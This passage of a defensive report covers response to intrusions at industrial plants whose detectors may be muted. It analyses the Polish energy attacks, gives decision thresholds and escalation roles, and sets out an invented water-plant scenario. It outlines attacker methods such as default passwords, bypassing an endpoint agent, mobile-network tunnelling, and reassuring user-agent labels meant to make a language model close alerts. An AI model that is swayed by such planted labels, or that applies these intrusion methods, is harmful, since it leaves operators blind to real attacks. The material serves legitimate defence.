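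This is good evidence that an endpoint detector can limit the damage even when an intruder has administrator rights. The same wiper damaged control computers at some of the farms, where CERT Polska mentions no endpoint detector. The case is much weaker evidence for machine learning, since a canary file works by a fixed rule and neither CERT Polska nor ESET credits a learned model. The alarm came only after the wiper had begun to overwrite files.

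The attackers bypassed the detector on at least one server by booting the machine from their own small Linux system. They then overwrote parts of its disks. An agent installed in a server's usual operating system does not run when the machine boots from a different one.

The detector may also have survived only because the attackers left it alone. *Cyberbezpieczeństwo infrastruktury krytycznej*, a set of conference slides by Szała (2026), says they had the rights to switch it off but did not. Szała is a director at Mikronika, which supplied some of the controllers damaged at the farms. Responders can't count on such restraint, as the Gentlemen's intrusions showed. ESET itself says defence becomes extremely difficult once an intruder has this level of access.

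### Signs from March onwards

Intruders had been in the large plant's network long before December. Between March and May, someone logged in to an internal gateway computer from the firewall's address and moved from there to the domain controller. The intruder took screenshots and looked mainly at machines with "scada" in their names, a common term for supervisory systems. Most of this happened during business hours, when it would have attracted less attention.

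About a month after the intruder reached the domain controller, the endpoint detector recorded a probable attempt to steal passwords from memory. In the second half of July, the intruder copied the network's entire account database. More signs appeared late in the year, including VPN logins through the Tor anonymity network and another detection of attack tools. Someone also added a firewall rule that allowed all traffic to one device, with logging switched off. The rule's name imitated that of an institution already in the firewall's settings.

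CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was responsible for both periods of activity, and it does not describe how the plant responded to the earlier detections. Szała says that the security systems recorded both intrusions but nobody dealt with them, and that the stolen passwords stayed in use until November or December. This brief account comes from a supplier, and its statement that about 100 workstations were encrypted differs from CERT Polska's account. However, the lack of response that Szała describes fits the published timeline, which includes no response to the July theft.

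If Szała is right, the plant had about five months after the theft to change its passwords and look for the intruder. Changing the Windows passwords might not have been enough, because the attackers who returned late in the year used accounts stored in the firewall. An inquiry in the spring would have had to trace the odd logins to the firewall, which their source address pointed to.

The detector worked both in the spring, when it recorded the password theft, and on 29 December, when it stopped the wiper. The canary files limited the damage, but investigating the spring detection might have prevented the attack altogether.

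### Thirty farms out of contact

Each wind or solar farm connects to the grid through a substation, which is usually unstaffed. A remote terminal unit there sends measurements to the grid operator and passes on commands. The attackers got in through firewalls whose VPN did not require a second login factor, then logged in to many of the devices behind them with default passwords. At most of the farms they loaded corrupted software onto the remote terminal unit, which made it restart endlessly, and at others they deleted the unit's files.

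The grid operators lost communication with the farms and remote control of them, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk, although losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid. An operator who has lost contact with a farm can't check remotely what the intruder does next, so someone may have to go to the site.

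A lost connection usually has a harmless cause. Suppose a grid operator is connected to 300 farms and loses contact with three of them on an average day. Independent faults would practically never cut off 30 in one morning, but a snowstorm, a mobile network failure or an attack could. The operator should check what the lost farms have in common. If they are spread across several weather areas and mobile networks but use the same firewall, an attack becomes much more likely.

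The order of the failures may also help distinguish an attack from an accident. Within the Polish substations, devices failed in ascending order of network address, which a storm would not cause. Dragos, a security company that took part in the response, notes in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* that small sites often share a standard configuration, so an attack that works at one can work at many.

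### The smaller plant, hour by hour

The attackers reached the smaller plant through a wind farm that had no direct connection to it. Both sites had a device on a private mobile data network, which a grid operator used to communicate with remote equipment. The wind farm's device was a cellular router, and the plant's was a WAGO controller with a built-in modem. Any device on the network could connect to any other.

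The grid operator required its communication with the wind farm's remote terminal unit to use a serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder to reach the operator's own systems. The wind farm complied, but the router's administration page was on a second connection that no rule covered, behind the firewall that the attackers had taken over.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 18 December | The attackers scan the mobile network, find the WAGO controller and log in with its default password. Their first steps inside the plant include failed logins to its firewall, which they repeat three days later |
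| Sunday 21 December | They scan the plant's network, starting in one part with the address of the supervisory system |
| 22 December | They try to log in to two computers by remote desktop, apparently without success |
| 25 December | They connect to three Siemens controllers |
| 29 December, about 5:30 a.m. | Their activity in the plant's network resumes |
| About 7:00 | The attack on the control systems begins to affect the plant |
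| About 7:30 | Staff start to restore the equipment |
| About 10:10 | The attackers' last recorded activity in the plant's network ends |
| About 10:40 | They reset the router at the wind farm, and afterwards the wind farm's firewall |

CERT Polska gives the order of some steps between 5:30 and 10:10 but not their exact times. The attackers opened the supervisory system's web page, connected to a Siemens controller, and then connected to two more. Staff found the controllers in stop mode, with passwords that prevented anyone from restarting or reprogramming them. The turbine and the water treatment had stopped.

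The attackers also reset three network switches and seven serial device servers, which connect older equipment to the network. They changed the passwords and gave the devices unreachable addresses. The timing of the requests indicates that the attackers used a script. The Hacker News (2026) notes that every destructive step used a normal function of the device, so there was no malware for a scanner to find.

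The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* says recovery began roughly two hours after the controllers stopped. Those two hours appear to be counted from 5:30, when the attackers became active. According to CERT Polska's times, staff began restoring the equipment about half an hour after the attack took effect.

### Why staff blamed the contractor

Maintenance was under way at the plant, and engineers often stop a controller to load a new program, so a controller in stop mode was consistent with a contractor's error. Unknown passwords on three different models were harder to explain as a mistake. The addresses on the network devices were harder still, because the attackers had used values such as 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to refer to itself. A contractor would have no reason to give that address to ten devices.

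The public record does not show when staff noticed each of these changes, or whether they asked the contractor about them. Asking the contractor which controllers they had worked on that morning, and whether they had set a password, would have taken a few minutes. A denial would have left the shutdown unexplained, though it would not have proved an attack, since people may deny mistakes.

Maintenance can also suppress alarms. Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring* recommends an alert whenever someone stops a controller outside a scheduled maintenance window. That rule might well have produced no alert on 29 December. Checking which machine sent the command, even during maintenance, would be safer. The commands in this attack came through the WAGO controller, which was installed to exchange data with the grid operator and probably had no legitimate role in stopping a turbine.

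### What monitoring the plant had

The plant's network traffic records were detailed enough to show the scan, the failed connections and the timing of individual web requests. CERT Polska does not mention an intrusion detector at the plant, an alert before the shutdown, or anyone reading the records before 29 December. The case therefore shows how staff interpreted an attack when they had no warning, but it is not an example of a machine-learning detector failing.

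Netresec infers that the plant lacked sufficient monitoring. The company sells network forensics tools and training, but its inference is reasonable. The inference relies partly on CERT Polska's remark about a lack of logs, which in context seems to concern the damaged WAGO controller. The plant had useful records, but apparently nobody was watching them.

Checking traffic against a simple list of which machines normally communicate could have given more than a week's warning. Devices in a plant tend to exchange the same kinds of data with the same devices every day, so a controller that suddenly contacts every address in its network stands out. Someone on duty would also have had to receive the alert, because the scan took place on the Sunday before Christmas and the first connections to the Siemens controllers came on Christmas Day.

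### Restoring service while the intruder was active

The operators reset the Siemens controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. This removed the attackers' passwords and kept the outage short. They restored the turbine without knowing the real cause. Restoring service first made sense because 50,000 people relied on the plant for heat in freezing weather.

However, the attackers remained active for about 2 hours and 40 minutes after recovery began. Resetting the controllers undid the attackers' changes to them but left the route through the WAGO controller open, and CERT Polska does not describe anyone closing it. The attackers could probably have stopped the turbine again. Instead, they looked at the supervisory system once more, most likely to see the effect of their actions, and then damaged the WAGO controller, which cut off their own access.

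Disconnecting the plant's firewall from the internet would not have cut off the attackers, because they came in through the WAGO controller's SIM card. A plant therefore needs a list of all its outside connections, including mobile links that another company manages. While some staff reload the controllers, others can disconnect these links one at a time. They should phone the grid operator before cutting its data link, so that both sides can exchange essential readings by voice.

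If staff can't be sure they have closed every route, they should expect the equipment to stop again. Someone should stay beside the turbine, and the backups should stay on a computer that is not connected to the network. An intruder who can reach the backups could alter or delete them before the next attempt.

The recovery also destroyed evidence, because resetting the controllers deleted their logs. Siemens confirmed that the logs could not be recovered. Saving them first would have delayed the restart, and it is unclear whether the attackers' passwords would have allowed it. A reasonable compromise is to photograph each controller's display, restore whatever the heat supply depends on, and copy the logs from the less urgent controllers before resetting them. Meanwhile, staff can copy the network traffic records without delaying the recovery.

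### The records that settled the matter

The investigators worked backwards from the damage, using the plant's records, to the WAGO controller, but they could recover nothing from it, even in a laboratory. They first suspected that it had been exposed to the internet, but ruled this out by checking which devices of that type were visible on Polish internet addresses at the time. They then learned that it had a SIM card for the grid operator's private network, which gave them another possible route to investigate.

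| Record | What happened to it | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Logs on the Siemens controllers | Staff deleted them by resetting the controllers | Nothing |
| WAGO controller's storage | The attackers damaged it | Nothing |
| Wind farm firewall's logs | The attackers erased them with a reset | Nothing |
| Wind farm router's event database | It survived the attackers' reset | Repeated successful logins in December |
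| Mobile operator's logs | The attackers did not erase them | The connection from the router to the WAGO controller |
| Plant's network traffic records | They survived | The scan, the failed logins and the connections to the controllers |

The router's database survived a factory reset because the router ran a software version earlier than 7.07, and those versions kept the database for diagnostic purposes. The Record reports that investigators could reconstruct the attack only because the database survived. CERT Polska gives more weight to other logs. It matched times in the mobile network's logs with those in the plant's logs, and concluded that the attackers had most likely tunnelled through the WAGO controller. The router's logins supported this account but could not have established the whole route.

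The company that installed the router had changed its default password, and the investigators could not determine how the attackers got the new one.

An intruder may not leave an old database behind, so an organisation can arrange beforehand to get logs from its mobile operator, find out how long the operator keeps them, and send copies of its own traffic records to a machine that the plant network cannot reach. This investigation took more than three months, so logs kept for only 30 days could easily have been deleted before anyone knew to ask for them.

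CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to reach an industrial network through a private mobile network. It recommends preventing devices on such networks from connecting to one another, and trusting a network outside the plant's control no more than the internet. The Hacker News notes that an FBI and EPA advisory from July 2026 still lists private mobile networks among the isolated options for reaching plant equipment. The advisory is compatible with CERT Polska's advice if the operator has isolated the devices. Until a responder has confirmed that isolation, a sensor that reports over a private mobile network should not count as an independent check.

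### A report for information only

The plant reported the shutdown for information only, without calling it an attack. CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack anyway, because it knew of similar events. Unlike the plant, it knew that attackers had reset the same make of serial device server at the farms and given those devices the same unreachable address.

The timing alone would have justified a closer look. Suppose a country has 400 heat plants and each has an unexplained shutdown once in 200 days, a 0.5% chance on any given day. If attackers stop one of the plants once in ten years, the chance that they stop a given plant on a given day is about 0.00007%. An unexplained shutdown on an ordinary day then has about a 0.014% chance of being an attack.

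Now suppose that attackers are hitting energy sites across the country, and that there is an even chance that they have also stopped one heat plant. The chance for each plant is 0.5 ÷ 400, or 0.125%. The chance that an unexplained shutdown that day is an attack becomes:

0.125 ÷ (0.125 + 0.5) = 20%

These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the attackers choose plants at random. It still shows why, given the same report, staff at one plant could reasonably blame a contractor while a national team could reasonably suspect an attack.

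Reporting every unexplained shutdown would produce 730 reports a year in this example. The national team would spend about 122 hours reading them, at ten minutes each. It would need to investigate only the few that matched other events or had odd features. It would probably set the rest aside at first, but could return to one if a similar case came in later.

CERT Polska concludes that organisations should report unexplained failures as well as confirmed incidents. The Record contrasts this with the narrower reporting duties in the European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity law. A plant that does only what the law requires might therefore never report an unexplained failure, the kind of report that mattered in this case.

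The national team, CERT Polska, could connect the events without knowing who was responsible. In January, it linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group that Western governments associate with Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), while ESET attributed the wiper, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. The United Kingdom and the European Union formally blamed the FSB in July, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. CERT Polska has not attributed the attack on the smaller plant to anyone.

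By 15 January, the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026) was referring to attacks on two heat and power plants. The date of the smaller plant's report is not public, so it is unclear whether an earlier report could have helped anyone else. There may have been time to warn the large plant. If the wiper's build times are genuine, the attackers made their second and third versions for that plant at 2:17 and 3:10 p.m. Polish time, about seven and eight hours after the turbine stopped.

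## When to stop relying on the detector, and whom to tell

Staff at a plant often have to respond to an unexplained event before they know whether it is an attack. The operators in Poland restored their turbine without knowing why it had stopped, and managers at Petro Rabigh restarted their plant without a satisfactory explanation for the first shutdown. Staff can agree in advance how likely an attack has to be before they stop relying on the detector and take protective measures.

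### Comparing the cost of a step with the loss it prevents

Suppose a protective step costs C and, if an attack is under way, prevents a loss L. The plant pays C whether or not there is an attack. If it does nothing, it loses L with probability p, so its expected loss is p × L. The step is worthwhile when:

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

One such step is manual operation, which means running equipment by hand, using local gauges, without remote or automated control. If a shift of manual operation costs $20,000 and prevents a loss of $500,000, the threshold is 20,000 ÷ 500,000, or 4%.

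In the earlier example of a valve that moved without a command, engineers estimated a 20% chance of an attack before the SOC checked for alerts and found none. The table applies the threshold to the results of that calculation.

| State of the detector if an attack is under way | Chance of attack after silence | Expected loss without protection | Is a $20,000 shift of manual operation worthwhile? |
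|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.5% | $12,300 | No |
| Even chance of muting | 12.2% | $61,000 | Yes |
| Certainly muted | 20.2% | $100,800 | Yes |

The valve and the missing alert are the same in every row, so doubt about the detector is enough to change the decision, and it doesn't take much. With these figures, the chance of an attack passes 4% once there is a 7% chance that an attacker would have muted the detector.

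Manual operation may prevent only part of the loss, for example if the intruder has already damaged some equipment. If it prevents 60% of the loss, the threshold rises to 6.7%. If it prevents less than about a third, it isn't worthwhile even at 12.2%.

The cost of manual operation also recurs every shift. An expected loss of $61,000 justifies three shifts of it, so a plant with eight-hour shifts has about a day to find out whether its detector still works.

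A cheap check may be a better first step. Suppose two people can read the local gauges within an hour for $500, and that this reveals nine in ten attacks and wrongly suggests an attack 5% of the time when there is none. Normal readings would then lower the chance of an attack from 12.2% to 1.4%, and abnormal ones would raise it to 71%. If the plant changes to manual operation only after abnormal readings, its expected cost is about $9,700, less than half the cost of changing at once. Most of that is the loss from attacks that the check misses. Changing at once becomes cheaper if an attack has more than about a 19% chance of doing its damage during the hour of checking.

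### Where the rule fails

The rule compares sums of money, so it can't be used to decide whether to accept a risk to someone's life. Process safety engineers set limits at which a unit must stop whatever the cost, and a 2.5% chance of an attack is no reason to relax them. A burner whose only fast protection is in doubt should stay off even if the expected financial loss is small.

Manual operation is also dangerous, because it puts people close to hot or pressurised equipment that they may not have run by hand for years. Suppose a shift of manual operation adds a 0.1% chance of a serious accident, and an attack on the automated plant has a 1% chance of causing one. Even if manual operation removes all the danger from the attack, it is safer only when the chance of an attack exceeds 10%. At 12.2%, the two risks are nearly equal, and a small error in either estimate would make automation the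 safer choice. The process safety engineer may then prefer to shut the unit down in a planned way, or to leave the automation running while someone watches the gauges.

The loss is also hard to estimate, because the attacker may choose what to damage. If the loss could be anywhere from $100,000 to $5 million, the threshold for a $20,000 step ranges from 20% down to 0.4%. During an incident, people are likely to pick whichever figure supports what they already want to do. A plant can work out the likely losses for each unit in advance, when engineers have time to debate them.

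### The starting probability in late 2026

The result also depends on the engineers' initial estimate of 20%, and several official warnings from autumn 2026 are reasons to reconsider such estimates. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use agentic frameworks, software in which AI models carry out many steps of an intrusion without a person directing each one.

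The most prominent framework is ARTEX. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints a November alert in which the FBI lists energy and manufacturing among the industries that ARTEX users have targeted. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), dated 5 December, reports campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. In *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), Skinner explains that the FBI writes "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order. Skinner adds that CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some at critical infrastructure organisations.

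None of these warnings gives a rate an engineer could use in the calculation. They also concern whole organisations, and an attack on an energy company's customer website is very different from an attack on its turbines. Most of the techniques the FBI describes are for breaking into web applications, cloud services and login systems. An intruder might go on from there to the plant, as the intruders at Petro Rabigh went from the office network to the safety controllers, but many would have no interest in the plant.

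An engineer can still estimate how much a rise in attacks would matter. If attacks of every kind doubled and harmless faults stayed as common as before, the odds of an attack would double from 1:4 to 1:2, raising the probability from 20% to 33%. If attackers who use these tools accounted for only a third of the risk, and only that third doubled, the probability would rise to 25%.

| Assumed rise in attacks | Starting probability | After silence from an intact detector | After silence, with an even chance of muting |
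|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.5% | 12.2% |
| A third of the risk doubles | 25% | 3.3% | 15.6% |
| All of the risk doubles | 33% | 4.8% | 21.7% |

At a 4% threshold, the rise changes the decision only in the last row, and only when the detector is intact. If the detector is in doubt, manual operation is worthwhile in every row.

The NCSC also says that these frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, that they exploit no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. If an intact detector caught 99% of such attacks and raised no alarm, even the 33% probability would fall to 0.5%. But the NCSC cautions that future frameworks may be stealthier, and a detector that the attacker has muted won't report even a noisy attack.

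Officials' assessments have also changed quickly. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the NCSC warned of a marked rise in attacks. A plant should therefore review its starting probabilities every few months and record the reasons for each change. Otherwise, staff who have just read an alarming headline may raise an estimate that already accounts for the same news.

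### Three levels of doubt

Few people will work through Bayes' rule during a night shift, so a plant needs to turn the calculation into levels that staff can recognise. The table shows one way to do this.

| Level | Triggers | Time limit | Whom to inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained | An odd event that the detector did not flag, with no sign that anything is wrong with the detector | One hour to find the cause | Shift operator and security lead |
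| Doubtful | A missed seeded test, an agent whose newest events are old, a display that disagrees with a gauge, or an event still unexplained after an hour | Two hours to test the detector and decide on manual operation | Also the process safety engineer and plant manager |
| Presumed compromised | Evidence of tampering, an intruder with administrator rights over the detector, two independent checks that contradict it, or a safety trip without a known cause | 30 minutes to decide how to run the plant, then a review every shift | Also everyone on shift, connected companies such as the grid operator, and the national response team |

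The levels differ in how far staff should rely on the detector. While an event is only unexplained, the SOC can treat a lack of alerts as evidence against an attack. Once the detector's reliability is doubtful, staff should give no weight to a lack of alerts but still act on any alert the detector raises. If they presume the detector is compromised, they should also stop trusting anything that shares its data path, model or administrator accounts, which may include the control-room displays.

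A safety trip with no known cause goes straight to the highest level, even if nobody has found a fault in the detector. The joint inquiry described in the Petro Rabigh case begins before any restart.

The first two limits total three hours because some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in less time than that, according to the alert that Hays Post reprints. Keeping to the limits doesn't guarantee a timely response, since an intruder may have been inside for weeks before anyone notices an odd event. A unit that can become dangerous in 20 minutes needs much shorter limits.

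When a time limit expires without an explanation, the level should rise automatically, so that a junior analyst doesn't have to argue for it and the case doesn't lapse because everyone is busy. Lowering the level should require evidence, such as a faulty part that reproduces the event on a test bench, or a full set of hand readings that agree with the displays. A night without further events is not enough, because the intruder may be waiting.

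The triggers should also cover alerts that a language model has closed. The FBI warns that attackers may put reassuring words such as "authorized" or "security-scan" in a web request's user agent. If a model closed an alert because of such a label, the SOC should treat the model's other verdicts as doubtful until someone confirms that the scan was genuine.

### Who may order manual operation or a shutdown

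The SOC can judge whether a detector is trustworthy, but usually not whether stopping a pump is safe, and the people who can judge that may know nothing about the detector. A plant should therefore decide in advance what each person may do without anyone else's approval.

| Person | May do without asking | May not do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shift operator | Stop equipment or trigger an emergency shutdown when people are in danger or the process nears a limit | Return a suspect unit to automatic control |
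| Process safety engineer | Forbid a step that would add danger, and require a unit to stop when its protection is in doubt | Declare the network free of intruders |
| Security lead | Set the level of doubt, save evidence, and withdraw the detector's permission to act automatically | Disconnect or restart anything the process depends on |
| Plant manager | Order manual operation or a planned shutdown once the process safety engineer has agreed how to do it | Overrule a safety limit or restart after an unexplained trip |

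Operators must be allowed to stop equipment however much or little they doubt the detector. An operator who sees a vessel about to overflow should act first and report afterwards, without waiting to hear whether the cause is an attack. But running the plant manually for a whole shift needs extra people and affects customers, so the plant manager should order it.

Each role needs a named person, a named deputy and phone numbers on paper, because an attack may come at a weekend or on a holiday, as those at Petro Rabigh and in Poland did. If neither the plant manager nor the deputy answers within 15 minutes, the shift operator should be able to order manual operation on the process safety engineer's advice, so that this costly decision does not have to wait until Monday.

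This division of roles conflicts somewhat with the FBI's advice. Because AI-enabled attacks move so fast, the FBI recommends that organisations automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems, and let security staff review the action afterwards. That makes sense on an office network, where someone loses an hour's work if a system is isolated by mistake. In a plant, automatic isolation could cut operators off from equipment they are controlling.

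A reasonable middle course is to automate containment for office computers and remote-access accounts, but require a phone call to the shift operator before anyone isolates a controller or an operator's screen. If the process safety engineer has confirmed beforehand that the plant can run without a link, the security team can automate cutting that link too.

### What CISA and its partners advise

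The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies covers AI in OT generally, including models that predict maintenance or help control equipment. It advises owners to set thresholds for "defaulting back to non-AI systems", for example when an AI system's outputs fall below performance or safety limits, and to have a way to return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. The agencies want plants' existing safety and incident response procedures to include the steps for bypassing or replacing a failed AI system.

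The agencies repeatedly raise over-reliance on AI as a concern in their guidance. Operators who depend on an AI system may miss a safety-critical problem that it misses, and they may gradually lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. The agencies recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature and voltage readings or their own senses. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

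The agencies' advice is sound but voluntary, and a plant would have to fill several gaps before using it as a decision rule. The agencies give no figures for the thresholds, do not say who decides to return to manual control and set no time limits. Plants differ so much that a common figure might do more harm than good, but it is harder to see why the agencies don't tell each plant to name a decision-maker.

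A threshold on the AI system's outputs has a more basic weakness, because a muted detector's output looks the same as a healthy one's on a quiet day. The plant needs thresholds on evidence about the detector, such as the share of seeded tests it catches, the age of its newest data or how many hand readings disagree with it. The plant might stop relying on the detector after it misses two seeded tests in a row, which in the earlier example meant a 92% chance that the detector had stopped working.

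When engineers stop relying on a detector, the process keeps running without an immediate substitute, unlike when they switch off a model that controls equipment. But nobody is watching for intruders. The detector's replacement might be fixed rules about which machines may communicate, along with someone to read the results and regular rounds to check the gauges. A plant should write down that replacement and practise using it, because bypassing the detector without one leaves the plant more exposed than before.

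### Telling the people who run the plant

A message that merely asks operators to be vigilant because of a possible cyber incident gives them nothing to do. They need to know which displays to doubt, what to check by hand and when they will hear more. For a boiler, the message might be:

"The pressure and water level for boiler 2 may be false on both the control-room screens and the panel beside the boiler. Boiler 1 is not affected as far as we know. Read the mechanical pressure gauge and the sight glass every 15 minutes, write the figures on paper and radio them to the control room. If they differ from the screen, call the process safety engineer. Do not restart any controller. The next message will come by radio at 15:00, even if we have nothing new."

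Without a fixed time, silence would be ambiguous here too. If no message comes at 15:00, the operators know something has gone wrong and can send someone to ask. The message should also state how far to trust the other displays, because operators can't run the plant if they think every reading may be false, but may trust nearby readings too much if they hear of only one false reading.

Experiments on automation suggest that people need this kind of specific instruction. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task in which they monitored gauges. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them to events that needed attention. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. The gauges gave both groups the information they needed, so the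 difference came from how closely the students watched them.

A steady record of good performance can make people more likely to miss a detector's failures. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to do several flight tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. Participants caught about 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they detected faults very well in both conditions.

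Neither experiment involved plant operators or an attacker, so the percentages are unlikely to apply directly to a control room. Trained staff who know their equipment may do better, though years of working with a detector that is nearly always right could make them less watchful. The last result of Parasuraman and colleagues is the most useful to a plant manager. It suggests that during a suspected attack, one person should do nothing but read and compare the gauges, because someone who is also answering phones and adjusting valves is likely to miss a discrepancy.

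### Reporting deadlines

The duty to report may begin before anyone has proved an attack. In the European Union, the NIS2 directive requires organisations in important sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident can be significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption, even if it has not yet done so. A plant that presumes an intruder controls its detector may therefore have to report while still running normally.

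NIS2 also allows voluntary reports of lesser incidents and near misses. The smaller Polish plant's report "for information only" shows how useful these can be. A plant in the EU could file one whenever its detector reaches the doubtful level, if the national team is willing to receive that many.

The main American rule, under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022, is not yet in force. It would require organisations to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. In July, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) described the final rule as about two months away. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November. Meanwhile, CISA has expanded its reporting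 form to ask for more detail about attackers' techniques.

Many American plants already have other reporting duties. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The electricity reliability standard CIP-008, for example, gives operators of major grid equipment one hour to report an incident after they determine that it is reportable.

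The security lead should therefore keep a single sheet listing every deadline that applies to the plant, the event that starts each one and the number to call. During an incident, someone should record when the level of doubt changed and why, since a regulator may later ask when the plant became aware. The first report can be brief and uncertain, but it should say that the detector may be compromised, so the agency doesn't take the absence of alerts as evidence that the intruder has gone.

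### The cost of false escalation

A plant that follows the 4% threshold will often switch to manual operation when there is no attack. At a 12.2% chance of attack, about seven in eight shifts of manual operation are unnecessary. The plant spends an average of $164,000 on manual operation for each real attack, which is still much less than the $500,000 it saves.

Most events should never lead to manual operation. Suppose a plant has 50 unexplained events a year, and each costs $200 to check. Ten reach the doubtful level, at $1,000 each for tests and phone calls, and two of those lead to a shift of manual operation, at $20,000 each. The total is $60,000 a year, so the system pays for itself if it prevents one $500,000 loss about every eight years. Whether it would do so depends on the plant, and a small site with little to lose may reasonably choose a higher threshold.

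The money may matter less than the effect on staff. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors distract operators, add to their mental load and can cause further mistakes. If weary or sceptical staff do the hand checks properly only half the time, manual operation prevents half the loss, and the threshold doubles to 8%. If they do them properly a third of the time, the threshold rises to 12%, which leaves almost no case for acting at 12.2%. An attacker could exploit this by causing a series of harmless anomalies to tire staff before the real attack.

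Telling staff what each inquiry found helps keep their trust, even if the cause was only a loose cable. Removing the common causes of false escalation also helps. If a quarter of the events come from one unreliable level sensor, replacing it is better than teaching people to ignore it, because people who ignore the sensor can miss signs of a real attack.

A few false escalations in a row are weak evidence that the estimates are wrong, and so a poor reason for managers to raise the threshold. If the chance of an attack is 12.2% each time, six escalations in a row will all be false about 46% of the time. Twenty in a row would all be false only about 7% of the time, so such a run would be a good reason to lower the starting probability, provided that the inquiries were thorough enough to have found an attack.

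## A worked response at a water-treatment plant

The incident in this section is invented, but attackers did hit many American waterworks in the summer of 2026. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued with the Environmental Protection Agency on 30 July, reports incidents at water utilities in at least seven states since 27 July. The attackers reached controllers over the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some utilities took systems offline, ran them manually and told customers to boil their water. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) adds that the attackers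 most often used controllers connected directly to a cellular modem.

False displays have a recent precedent too. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), written with six other agencies, reports that attackers altered the data on operators' screens. They also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without operators knowing. Only the deceived ML detector in this story has no such precedent.

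### The plant, the guides and the clock

The plant supplies 40,000 people. Pumps send treated water from a tank to the town. A PLC sets the tank's fill rate using readings from a level sensor. An ML intrusion detector checks the readings that the PLC sends to the control room. A separate safety controller stops the chlorine dosing if the concentration gets too high. Two operators work the night shift.

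Three official guides cover much of the response. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies to any organisation. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82 Revision 3, 2023) covers industrial equipment. CISA's *Incident Response Guide* (2024), written with the FBI and EPA, is for water utilities. It follows the four phases of NIST's 2012 incident guide, which the 2025 guide replaced, so a plant that uses both the CISA guide and the 2025 NIST guide will find similar steps under different names.

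In the last column of the table, "official" means one of these guides or FBI notices recommends the step. "Adapted" means one of them recommends something similar for ordinary incidents. "Inference" means the step rests on the cases and experiments in earlier sections.

| Time | Who does what | Evidence | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The shift operator reads the hand gauge on the tank | Gauge 2.90 m, display 3.40 m, detector normal | Measure again by another method | Inference |
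| 02:20 | The operator lowers a measuring tape into the tank | 2.87 m | Stop trusting the display | Inference |
| 02:24 | The operator phones the people on call from a landline | Two hand readings against one display | Treat the detector as doubtful | Adapted |
| 02:55 | An instrument technician measures the level sensor's signal | The signal corresponds to 2.75 m | Rule out a faulty sensor | Official |
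| 03:05 | The security lead completes two seeded tests | No alert from either | Presume the detector compromised | Inference |
| 03:10 | The security lead starts to copy evidence | The detector is still running | Do not restart it | Adapted |
| 03:25 | The plant manager orders manual operation | The tank is down to 2.65 m | Fill the tank by hand | Official |
| 03:45 | The process safety engineer tests the safety controller | The chlorine dosing stops as it should | Keep dosing, with regular hand tests | Adapted |
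| 04:05 | The security lead cuts remote access | A list of the plant's outside connections | Keep the link to the booster station for now | Official |
| 04:20 | The plant manager phones the authorities | The logbook so far | Agree whether customers need a warning | Official |

### Two readings and a phone call

A hand gauge can stick, so the operator has to take the second reading with a tape, which shares no parts with the gauge or the sensor. The tape shows 2.87 metres at 02:20 and 2.82 at 02:35, so the tank is losing about 20 centimetres an hour while the display stays near 3.40.

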